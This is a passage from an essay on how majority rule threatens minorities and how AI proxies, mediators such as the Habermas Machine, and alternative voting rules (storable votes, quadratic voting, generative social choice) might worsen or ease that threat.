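Madison expected representatives to slow the majority down. Half a century later, Tocqueville wrote in *Democracy in America* that American legislatures did little to slow it. Voters replaced their legislators after very short terms and increasingly made them pledge to vote a certain way. He thought this was the same as the majority deliberating in the marketplace, except for the noise. An AI proxy that acted as a strict delegate would take this practice to its limit.

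Tocqueville also noticed that a majority's attention moves on. A campaign to reform American prisons had persuaded the public to build new ones designed to rehabilitate inmates. During the construction, the public forgot the old prisons, which still held many people and became dirtier and harsher, although nobody had voted to treat those prisoners worse. In a country with a referendum every week, voters could start many such projects and lose interest in each, and the people who suffered would often be too few or too unpopular to win the next vote.

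Tocqueville's remedy was to divide power among institutions that the majority did not fully control. He wanted a legislature that represented the majority without obeying its every passion, an executive with some power of its own, and independent courts. He thought a country with all three could still be democratic. He argued that America's laws offered no firm barrier against tyranny, though he did not claim that tyranny was common there.

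In Tocqueville's America, the national majority had to rely on towns and counties to carry out its decrees, and it could not direct them all the time. Tocqueville called these local bodies "concealed break-waters" against popular excitement, and thought that American majorities still lacked the more perfect instruments of tyranny. Automated administration could supply those instruments. If a referendum cut off benefits for an unpopular group, and software applied the result to every account that night, no county clerk would have a chance to delay, object or quietly make an exception.

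Tocqueville's Pennsylvania example, however, is a reason not to rely too much on local officials. The law there protected the minority, but the officials who should have enforced it were afraid to. Software that carried out the law exactly might have put every eligible Black resident on the voting roll, although it could not have protected them on the way to the polls. Officials' reluctance to enforce the law therefore helps a minority when the law is hostile to it and harms the minority when the law protects it. Independent courts are a better safeguard because they can be asked to treat the two cases differently.

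### Mill on what no majority should decide

In *On Liberty*, Mill argued that the phrase "self-government" is misleading because the people who hold power are often not the people they use it on. In practice, he wrote, the will of the people means the will of the largest or most active part of them, or of "those who succeed in making themselves accepted as the majority". This last group matters more now that a campaign can create thousands of fake supporters online.

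Madison and Tocqueville tried to make it harder for a majority to act. Mill instead limited what anyone may decide for others. He argued that society may coerce people, by law or social pressure, only to prevent harm to others. It may try to persuade them for their own good but not compel them. By this principle, a referendum to ban a small religion's services would be wrong even if 90% of voters supported it after a year of calm debate.

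This protects people from a settled majority as well as a hasty one. Mill observed that religious minorities in Europe asked for toleration once they saw they had no chance of becoming majorities. They needed a rule that would protect them even if they lost every vote.

Mill's principle is less useful for most ballot questions. Taxes, school budgets and bus routes require a common decision, and someone has to pay for it. The principle can rule out a town's ban on speaking a language at home, but it can't determine how much the town should spend on teaching that language. People also disagree about what counts as harm, so somebody would have to interpret and enforce the principle.

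### What a majority vote leaves out

There is a strong argument for deciding such common questions by majority. In *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* (1952), May proved that, when a group chooses between two options, majority rule is the only procedure that meets four conditions:

- **Decisiveness.** It gives a result, which may be a tie, for every possible set of votes.
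- **Anonymity.** It treats voters alike, so the result stays the same if two people swap ballots.
- **Neutrality.** It treats the options alike, so neither starts with an advantage.
- **Positive responsiveness.** If an option is tied or ahead and one voter moves toward it while nobody else changes, that option wins.

Most protections for minorities break one of these conditions. Requiring two-thirds of the vote to change a constitution gives the existing text an advantage, so it isn't neutral. Giving one ethnic group a veto makes the result depend on who cast which vote, so it isn't anonymous. Anyone who wants these protections has to explain why they justify some inequality between voters or options.

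May's theorem records each person only as for, against or indifferent, as Hansen (2009) shows in slides that share the title of May's paper. Its conditions are attractive partly because they ignore how much people care, who won last time, and how one decision affects another. Each omission can hurt the losing side, and software that counted every vote perfectly would not prevent this harm.

Suppose 100 people vote on closing a bus route to save money. Sixty drive and would each gain 1 unit of wellbeing from lower taxes, while forty depend on the bus and would each lose 3. The measure passes 60–40. The drivers gain 60 units and the bus riders lose 120, so the town is worse off by 60. Closing the route would have increased total wellbeing only if the bus riders had lost less than 1.5 each.

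Both sides could have done better by bargaining. If the forty riders had each paid 2 to keep the bus, they would have raised 80, enough to give every driver 1.33 instead of 1. The riders would have lost 2 each instead of 3. Legislators can make such bargains by trading support across several bills, but a yes-or-no ballot doesn't allow them. Some voting rules let people show how strongly they feel, but those rules have other problems.

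A policy can oppress a minority even if it produces a net gain. If the drivers had gained 3 each, closing the route would have produced a net gain of 60 and left the riders just as badly off. That may be acceptable for a bus route but not for a ban on the riders' religion, so counting how strongly people feel cannot replace Mill's limit.

The second omission is what happened in earlier votes. Suppose 60% of a town's residents speak one language and 40% another, and each group always votes together. The larger group wins every referendum, and the smaller group never influences a result. Members of the smaller group are a persistent minority, a group outvoted on most issues because the same majority forms each time.

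If a random 60% of residents won each vote, each resident would win six votes out of ten on average, and only about one in 10,000 would lose all ten. People can accept losing on those terms because they expect to win later. Tocqueville thought American parties respected majority rule for this reason. A fixed minority can't expect to win later, and holding votes more often only makes it lose more often. Losing ten votes on street furniture would merely annoy the minority, but its members' lives could become much worse if the votes were on schools, housing and policing.

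The third omission is how the decisions fit together. In Anscombe's paradox, which takes its name from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, most voters can lose most of the time even though a majority wins every vote. Suppose five people vote on whether to pay for a library, a pool and a park:

| Voter | Library | Pool | Park | Votes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No | 2 |
| B | No | Yes | No | 2 |
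| C | No | No | Yes | 2 |
| D | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| E | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Result | Passes 3–2 | Passes 3–2 | Passes 3–2 | |

All three measures pass, yet A, B and C each have to pay for two things they voted against. D and E are a minority, but they get everything they want because one of the other voters joins them on each measure.

These residents have the same preferences as the Red and Blue voters in Ostrogorski's paradox, with Blue as yes. That example seemed to support separate votes. But if the five residents had to accept or reject all three projects together, and each went by the number of projects they liked, they would reject the package 3–2. In a town with these preferences, Hidalgo's plan to unbundle politics would satisfy a majority on each project but could not also give most residents the overall result they prefer.

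Anscombe's paradox, in which more than half the voters lose more than half the time, cannot happen if the winning side averages 75% of the vote or more. This is one reason to require more than a bare majority when a town votes on many questions at once.

### How AI could make referendums cheap

In most places, citizens cannot yet force a vote every week, because starting one takes a lot of work. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, David Altman (2026) argues that AI could remove most of that work and, with it, much of what makes the votes legitimate. Altman, a political scientist in Chile who has long studied direct democracy, does not oppose it. His research suggests that citizen-initiated votes can act as a "safety valve", releasing anger that might otherwise lead to unrest. He thinks this works only where people can debate a proposal properly, civil society is strong, and people trust the institutions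 involved.

The argument begins with three costs that have limited the number of initiatives:

1. **Drafting.** A proposal has to survive review by the courts, so campaigners used to need lawyers. A single person with a chatbot can now produce a legal text in seconds.
2. **Collecting signatures.** AI can pick out the people who are easiest to persuade and tell volunteers which streets to visit and when. It can also create thousands of false supporters online, and real people may then join what looks like a popular movement.
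3. **Persuasion.** AI can write a different message for every voter. In a campaign against immigration, a retiree might see a video about pensions while a young environmentalist sees one about overpopulation.

Altman calls these costs filters, because they kept out proposals that lacked organized support. He argues that the same tools also damage the conditions that make direct votes safe. When each voter receives a private argument, voters no longer share one debate, and opponents cannot answer claims they never see. Short AI summaries may make people feel they understand a law when they have missed its trade-offs. Unions, charities and community groups need time to meet and agree on a position, so a campaign that produces a million messages in an afternoon can overwhelm them. The losing side may also doubt the result, even if officials counted every vote correctly.

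Altman tells a fictional story, set in 2029, about how this might end. In a large European country, a secretly funded AI model drafts an initiative for the mass deportation of undocumented migrants, gathers the signatures in days, and fills the internet with invented mothers, soldiers and factory workers who support it. The measure passes with 58% of the vote, and a constitutional crisis and violent protests follow. The majority in the story acts hastily, and its targets have little chance of ever outvoting it because undocumented migrants generally cannot vote.

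Altman also cites real votes. Some involved faked material, such as an audio recording of a candidate that circulated days before Slovakia's 2023 election. Two others show the danger of holding votes quickly. Hungary's government took only weeks to organize Voks 2025, a non-binding consultation on whether Ukraine should join the European Union. It then used the result in Brussels to support Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's opposition to Ukraine's membership. Qatar held a referendum in November 2024, only weeks after the emir announced it, and 90.6% of voters approved ending elections for the Shura Council, the country's advisory assembly.

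The Hungarian and Qatari examples show that a government can rush a vote and then present the result as the people's will. But governments, not citizens, initiated both votes, and Altman does not report that AI played a part in either, so they are weak evidence that AI will make citizens' initiatives more dangerous. They point to a simpler risk, that automated voting would make quick votes even easier for leaders who can already call them.

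The claim about costs is more convincing for drafting than for persuasion. Anyone can now get a plausible law from a chatbot. The city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, did so, though the text had errors. Altman asserts that personal messages are vastly more effective than broadcast ones, but he gives no measurement. Opponents of a proposal would also have the same tools, and members of a small group could use them to explain how it would affect them.

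The old cost of getting a proposal on the ballot favored rich industries, which could always pay for lawyers and signature collectors. Cheaper campaigns would let poor groups put forward their own proposals. But a permanent minority would gain little, because it would still need a majority to pass anything, and the larger group could use the cheaper process to win more often.

### What a cooling-off period can prevent

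Altman's main remedy for haste is a cooling-off period between the day an initiative qualifies and the day people vote on it. The law would reserve that time for moderated public debate. The delay would serve much the same purpose as Madison's senate, but voters rather than senators would reconsider the measure.

Altman also proposes labels on political material made by AI, and heavy penalties for anyone who uses AI to fake a popular movement. Public money would pay for tools that help journalists and civic groups check claims and explain ballot measures. Independent bodies would audit the AI systems that campaigns use, and online platforms would prompt people to read both sides before sharing an unverified claim. Altman admits labels have limits, because some AI models can already remove or alter the hidden marks that identify synthetic content.

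These measures would help against a majority that had been rushed or deceived. They would also slow voting, which would delay proposals that bring urgent relief to people in need. A short delay with an exception for emergencies would be reasonable, provided that a proposal's supporters cannot declare the emergency by themselves.

They would do much less against a settled majority. The 60% bloc in the earlier example could wait a year, hear every argument, read accurately labeled messages and still win ten votes out of ten. Debate might change some minds, and would at least force the majority to hear from the people it was about to outvote. But a town where votes follow language or religion needs more time and also either limits on what the majority can do or a different voting rule. Finding out how often real referendums harm minorities requires evidence as well as theory.

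### Waldron on losing a vote about rights

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron thinks people use the phrase "tyranny of the majority" too freely. In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006), he argues that losing a vote about rights is not in itself tyranny. Both sides of the abortion debate believe the other side's policy would violate someone's rights, so one of them will feel wronged whatever happens. The majority may also be right about which rights people have.

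Waldron distinguishes the decisional minority, the people who voted for the losing side, from the topical minority, the people whose rights the decision is about. The two groups can be very different, since many men support abortion rights and many women oppose them. Someone suffers tyranny only if the decision was wrong and they belong to the group whose rights it damaged. Waldron is most concerned about cases in which the two minorities are the same people, as when white legislators outvote Black legislators to keep privileges for white people.

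In the earlier examples, A, B and C lost most of their votes on the library, the pool and the park, but nobody violated their rights. The speakers of the smaller language lost ten votes, and whether that was tyranny depends on what the votes were about and whether the results were unjust. A long losing streak is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove tyranny. Waldron gives the example of Bolsheviks in the United States, who always lose but have no claim to special protection just because they lose.

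Waldron also asks why unelected judges should have the last word. A citizen who dislikes a law can ask why 500 legislators decided it, and why by majority vote. The answer is that she had an equal vote in choosing them, and that majority voting treats people as equals, a claim for which he cites May's theorem. If she asks the same about nine judges, the answers are much weaker. Elected politicians appointed them, but voters cannot remove them. The judges also decide by majority, sometimes by five votes to four, but they do not represent people who have a right to an equal say.

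Waldron limits his argument to societies with a working legislature and courts, where most people care about minority rights and disagree about them in good faith. He has in mind a legislature that debates bills at several stages, with committees and usually two chambers. An automated referendum would give each citizen a more direct say, but it might involve no debate. His defense of legislatures therefore supports giving citizens an equal say through a referendum, but it doesn't show that a quick referendum would treat rights with enough care.

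Waldron also concedes that people in a crowded lifeboat should not vote on whom to throw overboard, although they could vote on a general rule such as drawing lots. A referendum on the conditions for receiving a benefit resembles a vote on the rule, but one that removed the benefit from a single named group would be uncomfortably close to a vote on whom to throw overboard.

Waldron also accepts that his argument fails for what the US Supreme Court in 1938 called "discrete and insular minorities", groups that face prejudice and share too few interests with other people to build alliances. Black Pennsylvanians in Tocqueville's time would be a clear example. Courts may help such a group, but only if judges are less prejudiced than voters. Waldron objects to the assumption that the powerful are always more tolerant than ordinary people, and he notes that ending segregation in the United States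 eventually took an act of Congress as well as court rulings.

### An AI that could veto majority decisions

Some people might hope that AI, having made it easier for a majority to oppress a minority, could also prevent this by blocking any referendum result that violated the minority's rights. Waldron's questions about judges would be at least as hard to answer for an AI system. Voters could ask why this system and not another should decide, and why its view of a disputed right should count for more than theirs. A written list of rights would not be enough to answer them, since people who accept the same list still disagree about what it requires.

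A legislature could choose the AI system, which would give it roughly the same indirect authority as a judge. Any further argument for the system would have to rest on its results. Waldron concedes that if one institution were clearly better at identifying people's rights, this would count very heavily in its favor. But people don't agree on the right answers about abortion or affirmative action, so no one could test an AI against them. A panel of several AI systems would not solve this problem, because they might share the same mistakes.

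It also matters who controls the veto. If the town's 60% bloc could choose or retrain the system by an ordinary vote, it could pick one that approved everything the bloc did. Tocqueville made the same complaint about judges elected by the majority. If nobody could change the system, the minority would be protected only while the AI kept treating it well, and Pettit calls this kind of dependence domination. Requiring both language groups to agree on the system, and to renew it every few years, would avoid the worst of both problems, though either group could then refuse to agree.

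A weaker power would be easier to justify. British courts can declare that a law is incompatible with human rights, but the law stays in force and elected politicians decide what to do about it. Similarly, an AI system could check hundreds of referendum proposals, more than any court would have time to read, and flag those whose burdens would fall mainly on one group. After the vote, it could use district results and surveys to estimate whether that group had opposed the measure, without breaking ballot secrecy. A warning might lead to a longer delay, a second vote or a hearing before human judges.

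A warning from the AI would work well against haste and honest mistakes, because a majority that had not noticed the harm could change its mind. A settled and hostile majority could ignore every warning, so protecting an insular minority requires someone with the power to stop a measure, not only criticize it. A human court is better suited to hold that power than the AI, since its judges can hear from the people affected and have to give reasons that a later court can reject. The AI's warning could still help the minority bring its case to court before the measure took effect.

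## Using AI to help people deliberate, and voting rules that give minorities weight

A court can stop a measure that violates a minority's rights, but it cannot give the minority influence over ordinary decisions such as school budgets and bus routes. Some researchers hope that better discussion and voting rules could provide that influence. They would leave every decision with citizens or their representatives, and use AI only to help people understand the question and one another.

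In *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) defend this division of labor. They argue that people often revise their views when they have to justify them to someone who disagrees, and that they are then more willing to accept a result they did not want. Such exchanges are expensive to organize for large numbers of people. A citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen residents study a question and make recommendations, usually has 50 to 200 members. A public consultation can take comments from everyone, but few commenters answer each other.

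AI could summarize thousands of comments, translate them and filter out abuse at little extra cost per person. It can also make arguments less hostile. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues) describes an experiment in which Americans who disagreed about gun control accepted an AI's politer wording about two-thirds of the time, and the conversations improved when they did. Enríquez and colleagues want AI to reduce the time people spend finding information, but not the time they spend weighing it. An AI proxy that voted on its owner's behalf would let the owner skip the weighing altogether.

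Even if people voted more slowly and with better information, a 60% bloc could still outvote the other 40% every time. The rule for combining people's views therefore matters more to a persistent minority than the speed of voting. It also matters in AI tools that write one statement for a whole group, because the statement depends on how much each member's views count.

### How the Habermas Machine drafts a statement

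The best-known AI mediator is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. Its name refers to Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who argued that people reasoning together under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on small groups, usually of five, with questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The members never talk to each other. A round takes about 15 minutes:

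1. Each member privately writes a short paragraph giving an opinion and reasons.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these paragraphs.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the program uses the predictions to hold a simulated election.
4. Members rank several of the winning drafts themselves, and the program returns the group's favorite.
5. Members criticize that statement in writing, the machine drafts revised versions, and members rank those too.

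The second model is a limited kind of AI proxy, since it predicts votes. A wrong prediction may lose the group a good draft, but it does less harm than in a referendum because members still do the final ranking. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that when researchers removed parts of the system one at a time, they found that the simulated election contributed most to the statements that groups endorsed.

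### What the experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups and picked one member of each at random to act as mediator. These mediators got some training and the promise of a bonus for writing statements their group liked. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the person's 44%. This modest lead was over amateurs, so it doesn't show how the machine would compare with a professional mediator. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but detected no difference in whether they included the minority's view.

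Groups were also less divided afterward. The gap between the majority and the minority, which is 60 percentage points when a group splits 80% to 20%, grew by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. People who only read each other's opinions did not move closer together. However, opinions converged similarly in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the effect may be due more to private mediation than to AI.

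To see how the machine treated minorities, Tessler and colleagues placed every opinion and statement on a scale from one side of the question to the other. In groups that disagreed, the minority made up 29% of members on average. Minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, in proportion to the minority's size, and 0.36 in the revised ones. The weight probably rose because the first statement suited the majority, so the minority had more to criticize.

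Members' own opinions, however, moved toward the majority more often than toward the minority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, and the minority in 20% to 26%. A minority could therefore gain influence over the wording while losing supporters. That is not unfair if the majority had better arguments, but it makes a minority's weight in the text a poor measure of its power over the decision.

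The researchers also held an online citizens' assembly with a group of 200 people that resembled the UK population. Over three one-hour sessions, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier to get rose from 39% to 51%. Opinions on Brexit did not change. The assembly had no expert witnesses, and *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the machine does nothing to inform participants. If five people shared a false belief about asylum law, the machine could turn that belief into a clear and popular statement.

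### Agreement on a text

Some critics think the Habermas Machine is wrong to pursue consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites an argument by Volpe that Habermas did not want deliberation steered toward consensus. Five people might accept a paragraph about balancing growth with nature and still disagree about whether to build a road. Tessler and colleagues themselves warned in 2026 that seeking approval from much larger groups could produce short, bland statements.

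*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) uses a measure from political science that separates agreement from shared reasoning. Participants rate a list of considerations and rank several policies. A group scores well if any two participants agree about the policies to the same degree that they agree about the considerations. Two people who want opposite policies can therefore score well if they also disagree about the considerations. A group can also back the same policy without shared reasoning. The Habermas Machine experiments recorded whether people endorsed a text and whether they changed their position, but neither result shows whether people who agreed also shared reasoning.

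Flechtner applied the measure to 1,980 discussions in groups of five AI agents. The agents argued as politely and thoroughly as people do, but their initial views were only about a third as diverse as those in human assemblies. Their views moved further apart during discussion, whereas people's views usually move closer together. These results have little bearing on an AI that mediates between people, but they are a good reason not to replace an assembly's members with simulated ones.

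The machine uses the Schulze method, which compares drafts in pairs, both in the simulated elections and when members vote. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) also criticize this method because it lets a slight majority override everyone else. Suppose the model writes 99 neutral drafts that everyone considers equally good, and one that insults a minority. If 51% of members prefer the insulting draft, it wins. The weights that Tessler and colleagues measured were averages across many groups, so they cannot rule this out in any particular group.

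Chooi and colleagues would instead give each group the power to block drafts in proportion to its size. For example, 100 people could choose among 101 drafts by each striking out, in random order, the remaining draft they like least, which leaves one. A minority of 20 can remove 20 drafts, so a single draft that insults them will not be chosen. If the model had written 50 such drafts, one of them might be chosen, so the protection depends on what the model tends to write. The researchers have tested their method only on preferences that ChatGPT generated for imaginary voters.

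Minorities can also lose influence before any vote, when a model summarizes what people have said. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had 18 language models summarize 1,000 Americans' opinions on tariffs, and another 1,000 on how AI was changing their lives. Every model represented people who believed they held a minority view less well than it represented everyone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. A separate check found almost no gap for randomly chosen groups. The scores came from a program that matched human judgments only moderately well, so the exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain. The gaps are small, but an official who read only the summary could not notice them.

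### Polis and the use of AI in public consultations

Polis, an online platform that predates today's chatbots, avoids this problem by leaving people's words unchanged. Participants submit short statements and vote on other people's, and the software groups participants who vote alike. Low and colleagues say that Polis shows the shape of a disagreement rather than reducing it to a single text.

Polis favors statements that do well in every group. Suppose 800 participants form one group and 200 another. If 95% of the first group and 5% of the second support a statement, it has 77% approval overall. A second statement with 65% support in each group has 65% overall. An ordinary vote would pick the first statement, whereas Polis would highlight the second. This gives the smaller group real influence, but only if the software identifies it as a group. Polis also works with short, separate statements,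 so it can miss the reasoning behind them.

Governments already use AI to help citizens participate in decisions. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation*, a joint review with the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, examined 50 cases from 22 countries. The most common uses are analyzing comments, answering questions through chatbots, and translation (Bertelsmann Stiftung, 2026). In Cambridge, England, an AI tool roughly halved the time needed to analyze responses to a consultation. In Finland, more than 18,000 people took part in a national consultation on the Polis platform. The review also found risks, including biased data and dependence on closed commercial systems.

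These examples show that AI can make consultation cheaper and larger. But in almost every consultation officials can ignore what they hear, so the examples do not show that AI changed any decision in a minority's favor.

### Generative social choice

Several statements may serve a group with deep disagreements better than one. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for choosing them that comes with a mathematical guarantee. The name combines generative AI with social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting.

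Suppose 100 people are to be represented by five statements, with 20 people assigned to each. Any like-minded group of 20 is large enough to deserve a statement. If 20 or more people would all rate the same statement at least "excellent", then at least one of them must be assigned a statement that they rate at least that highly. The same holds for every other rating level. The guarantee covers every statement that anyone could write, including those nobody has thought of. Only one member of the group is guaranteed a good statement, but a statement that suits one member of a like-minded group will usually suit others.

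The procedure looks for a statement that a group of 20 people would all rate as highly as possible, adds it to the list, sets those 20 people aside, and repeats the search with everyone else. A majority can't take all five places, because its members leave the search as soon as they have a statement. Fish and colleagues proved that this works if someone can write the best statement for any set of people and knows how each person would rate it. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o for both tasks. Its predicted ratings were off by an average of 0.93 on a seven-point scale, so in practice the guarantee holds only approximately.

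In August 2024 the researchers surveyed 100 Americans about abortion and produced five statements from their answers. Three supported abortion rights, one opposed them, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but called for it to be legal in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 people then rated the statements. When the researchers matched 20 people to each statement, 84 of the 100 said theirs captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. When GPT-4o wrote five statements without the procedure, 78 people gave theirs ratings that high.

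The researchers chose the matching that gave the highest average rating, so these figures show the best possible fit. The lead over ordinary GPT-4o is also small for a sample of 100. A better test is to look for a neglected group, whose members would all rate one statement on the rival list higher than any of them rated the statement they were matched with. The largest such group had five members under the new procedure and nine under ordinary GPT-4o. A group would need at least 20 members to violate the guarantee.

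A follow-up with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), gives common opinions more space on the list than rare ones. Otherwise, a list with one statement in favor and one against could suggest that opinion is evenly split when it isn't. Even after publishing a fair list of five views on abortion, a country still has to adopt one law, so a minority that wants to influence the law needs a different voting rule.

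### Supermajorities and double majorities

The oldest protection is a supermajority rule, which requires more votes than a simple majority. If a town needed two-thirds to pass a measure, its 60% bloc could not act without some support from the other 40%. The rule would not help a minority of 20%. It also protects existing arrangements, fair or not. If the smaller group's schools have always received less money, a supermajority rule makes the inequality harder to correct. It can also block large majorities. In 2024, 57% of Florida's voters supported an amendment to protect abortion rights, but it failed because the state requires 60%.

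A double majority rule requires a measure to win two counts. Amendments to the Swiss constitution need a majority of voters nationwide and a majority in most cantons, the states that make up the country. This protects people who are concentrated in small cantons but not a minority scattered across all of them.

In Northern Ireland's assembly, certain decisions need support from both unionists and nationalists. Members who belong to neither group count for less in these votes. Until 2022, a single party with enough seats could also demand this joint support in almost any other vote. In 2015 unionists used this power to block same-sex marriage even though a narrow majority voted for it, so a rule that protected one minority kept another from gaining a right. Such a demand now needs the backing of 30 members from at least two parties.

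### Storable votes

A supermajority rule helps a minority block proposals, but it gives them the same power whether they care a great deal or hardly at all. In the earlier bus route example, sixty drivers would each gain 1 unit of wellbeing from closing the route and forty riders would each lose 3. If votes reflected how much people cared, the riders would win by 120 to 60. But everyone would have a reason to exaggerate if the town just asked how strongly they felt, so people have to give something up to show how much they care.

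Under storable votes, a system that the economist Alessandra Casella proposed in 2005, a minority can win a decision it cares about by giving up influence over others. Each person receives one vote per question but can save votes for the questions that matter most to them. Suppose a town of 40 bus riders and 60 drivers votes on whether to close the bus route and whether to install new street lamps. If the riders each put both votes into keeping the route, they have 80 votes. If the drivers each use one vote per question, they have only 60 votes for closing it, so the route stays open. The riders have no votes left for the lamps, so the drivers decide that question.

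Because everyone has the same number of votes, nobody can buy influence with money. But a well-organized majority can still win everything. The sixty drivers have 120 votes between them. If they learned of the riders' plan, they could agree to cast 81 on the bus route and the other 39 on the lamps, and win both.

A minority's best defense is to be unpredictable. Casella, Jean-François Laslier and Antonin Macé (2017) tested this in a laboratory with groups split into a fixed majority and a fixed minority. The minority won about as often as theory predicted, even though players did not follow the ideal strategy. Minority players mostly understood that they had to concentrate their votes where the majority would not expect it.

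Combining storable votes with AI proxies could put the minority at a disadvantage. If officials published the proxies' forecasts before the real vote, as Gersbach and Martinelli suggest, the majority would learn where the minority planned to spend its votes. A majority that controlled the ballot could also put three harmful measures on it at once, forcing the minority to choose which one to fight.

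### Quadratic voting

Quadratic voting, which the economist Glen Weyl proposed, lets people buy extra votes at a rising price. The total cost is the square of the number of votes, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and three cost 9. People keep buying until the next vote costs more than it seems worth to them. The price of each extra vote rises roughly in proportion to the number already bought, so someone who cares three times as much will buy about three times as many. At a flat price, the people who cared most might spend everything they had on a single question.

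The bus route would then produce this result:

| Group | People | Effect of closing the route on each | Votes each | Credits each | Total votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 60 | Gain 1 | 1 | 1 | 60 |
| Bus riders | 40 | Lose 3 | 3 | 9 | 120 |

The total votes match the total gains and losses, so the route stays open. If each rider would lose only 1, the drivers would win 60–40, as in an ordinary vote. Under quadratic voting, then, a minority wins only when it has more at stake in total than the majority.

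In Weyl's original version, credits were real money, which gives the rich an advantage. Suppose the drivers are wealthier, so a dollar means a third as much to them. They would each buy three votes instead of one and close the route by 180 votes to 120. Organizers can avoid this by giving everyone the same number of artificial credits. Democratic members of Colorado's House of Representatives used this method in 2019 to rank spending bills. But a minority with many interests under threat must spread its credits thinly, while a group that cares about one question can spend all its credits on it.

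Collusion is harder to prevent. One person who wants nine votes has to spend 81 credits, but nine people who cast one vote each spend only 9 in total. Anyone who could recruit allies or create false identities would get votes for far fewer credits. AI has made convincing false identities much easier to produce, so quadratic voting would need very secure checks on who is voting.

Casella and Luis Sanchez tested storable votes and quadratic voting with California residents, using four proposals for the state's 2016 ballot. Under both rules minorities sometimes won, and the researchers estimated that average welfare was higher than under majority voting. The votes had no legal effect, so nobody had much reason to organize or cheat. People would have more reason to do so in a real campaign, so the results may be too favorable to these rules.

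### Letting turnout settle who decides

A voting rule can also determine which institution has the final say. In *Cloud Voting*, Gersbach and Kolleck (2026) propose that a random panel of citizens and the parliament each vote on the same yes-or-no question. The panel's majority decides if enough of its members vote, and parliament decides otherwise. With a threshold of 400, for example, the panel would decide if 500 members voted, but parliament would decide if only 300 did.

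The reasoning is that people learn about a question and vote on it when it affects them strongly, so high turnout is a sign that the question is important and the voters are informed. Gersbach and Kolleck show that a single turnout threshold is best if parliament has little or no bias. If parliament is so biased that it ignores what it knows, citizens should always decide. A moderately biased parliament may follow its bias on small questions and its information on large ones. High turnout then suggests that both decisions are more reliable, and the best rule may switch authority back and forth between parliament and citizens as turnout rises.

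Unlike frequent automated referendums, the proposal could spare voters minor technical questions they have no time for. But the model assumes that citizens want the same outcome and differ only in what they know and how much a question affects them, so its results do not apply to drivers and bus riders, who want different outcomes. A campaign that stirred up a majority against a small group might raise turnout enough to take the decision away from parliament, where the group may have had a better chance of being heard. The calculations also treat turnout as given, but people who preferred parliament's answer could stay at home to keep the panel below the threshold.

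### The power of whoever designs the mediator or the rule

All these designs give power to unelected people. The designers of a mediator choose its goals, what it learns from and how it combines opinions. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Palomo Hernández's argument that each choice contains a view of what deliberation is for. MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'* summarizes Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg's response to the Habermas Machine study. They argue that people may trust the machine because they misunderstand such choices and think it more objective than it is.

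Even a slight bias could have large effects if AI rewrote much of what people said to each other. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) models this situation. As a simplified example, suppose average support for a policy is 50 on a scale of 100, and people's opinions depend one quarter on their original view and three quarters on what they hear. An AI assistant makes every message 2 points more favorable. After one round of conversation the average is 51.5, but people then repeat their new opinions, which the AI shifts again. The average eventually settles at 56, a rise three times as large as the change to each message, although no single message looks distorted.

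Human mediators can slant statements too. In the 2024 experiments, outside raters thought the human mediators' statements were more likely than the machine's to express the writer's own opinion. Tessler and colleagues also found no sign that slanted statements caused the changes in people's views. But a biased model could have a much wider effect than a biased human facilitator, because it could influence every meeting in a country in the same direction rather than just one meeting.

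A voting rule is easier to check than an AI model. If officials publish the rule and the anonymous rankings, anyone can work out who would have won under a different rule, and the losers can argue for that rule next time. Nobody can find a model's slant by reading its code, so people have to test its output. Fish and colleagues suggest letting participants vote on each other's statements alongside the AI's list of statements, and rejecting the list if any of the participants' statements reveals a neglected group. This would catch the omission of a sizable group, as long as one of its members had written down what the group thought.

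People also have to agree to adopt the rule. Gersbach and Kolleck follow a tradition in economics that judges rules from the standpoint of people who don't yet know which side they will be on. In a town already split 60–40 by language, people know their side. The larger group would have to give up power, and it may need a strong reason to do so. Switzerland adopted its double majority in 1848, a year after a civil war, and Northern Ireland's cross-community votes came out of the 1998 peace agreement.

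## Whether direct votes harm minorities more than legislatures do

No state has held an automated referendum, so the evidence on how such votes would treat minorities has to come from ordinary ones. Most of the world's referendums have taken place in Switzerland and the US states, and after decades of study researchers still disagree about whether they harm minorities more than legislatures do.

Elected politicians also hurt minorities, so examples of referendums that did so cannot show that direct votes are more harmful. The economist John Matsusaka, who heads a research institute on referendums, made this point in a 2005 review. Legislatures passed almost all the Jim Crow laws that segregated the American South, and elected representatives interned Japanese Americans during World War II. Matsusaka saw no convincing evidence that referendums undermined minority rights more often than legislatures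 did.

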